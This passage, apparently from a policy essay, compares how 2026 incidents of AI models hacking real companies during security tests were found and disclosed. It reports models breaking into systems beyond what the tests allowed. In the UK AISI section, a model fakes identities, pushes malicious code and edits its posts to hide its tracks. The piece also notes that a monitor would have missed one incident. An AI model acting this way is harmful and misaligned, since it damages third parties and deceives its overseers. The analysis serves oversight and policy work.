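The same fault had affected other developers. Irregular says it told all of them in late July, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Meta's case became public on August 5 through The Information's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* and a statement from Meta. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) adds that the model had reportedly altered the victim's internal systems.

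Google's model, Gemini, broke into three companies in May. It guessed passwords in one case and used login details from a public repository in the other two. Google confirmed this on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Willison (2026) writes that Google had known since July and didn't think the break-ins warranted disclosure, because the model did no harm and stopped once it recognised that a company was real. That may be a sensible standard for a single company, but officials trying to find out whether several developers had the same problem would have wanted to hear about Google's case in July.

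| Models involved | When it happened | Who found it, or told the developer | From then to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, at Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face; OpenAI also noticed | Days |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | Anthropic | Six days |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Anthropic, in August | Weeks |
| Meta's | Before late July | Irregular told Meta | About a week |
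| Google's | May | Irregular told Google | About seven weeks |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in a British government test | July 25–28 | UK AISI | Seven days |
| OpenAI's, on a German wiki | May and June | Outside researchers, in late August | About a week |

The wiki is the clearest case in which outsiders found the evidence first. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that researchers found more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI agents had left on a public programming site, apparently while coordinating with each other. Anyone could have seen the edits, but no one noticed them until about two months after the activity ended.

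In the public record, no government was first to notice any of the companies' incidents. An August letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal rules on testing and disclosure, and cited Reuters as its source for the Meta case. Irregular, a private contractor, may have known more about the shared fault in late July than any official. A law requiring evaluation companies to report such incidents would give a state a source other than the developers, although the developers are those companies' customers.

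### What the British testers saw for themselves

UK AISI discovered its own incident faster than most of the companies discovered theirs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The behavior began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour.

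In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to press the maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused. One AI agent also posted public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

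The institute held the logs, so it could establish which model had done what without waiting for Anthropic or OpenAI. This is good evidence that a state should own the means of testing. But the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran, so three days passed before it noticed.

### The company's first explanation was wrong

It is easier to find out what a model did than why. In July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic (2026) withdrew that explanation in September, after staff had re-run Mythos 5 from points partway through the record and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence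 was unambiguous.

Anthropic now blames the incident on biased reasoning and recklessness. In a simulated repeat of the situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models about 30%. One of the company's new monitors would have missed the original incident, because the model's written reasoning would have led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

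These findings support the view that developers may not understand their own systems. They also show why inside access matters, since Anthropic could correct itself only by experimenting on the model. Outsiders can now read Anthropic's published record of the Mythos 5 incident, but most can't repeat the experiments.

### Limits of the two cases

Governments may have known more than they disclosed. An intelligence agency could have learned about Mythos Preview in March, or traced the attack on Hugging Face before OpenAI came forward, without leaving any public sign. The list of break-ins also includes only those that someone found and made public. Anthropic overlooked its own fourth incident for months, so there may well be others.

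The break-ins are also not separate tests of how well outsiders can detect trouble, because one contractor's environments account for most of them and each discovery prompted the search that led to the next. Both cases concern hacking, which has well-developed tests and leaves traces on other people's computers, whereas a model that sped up AI research tenfold inside a company would have no victims to report it.
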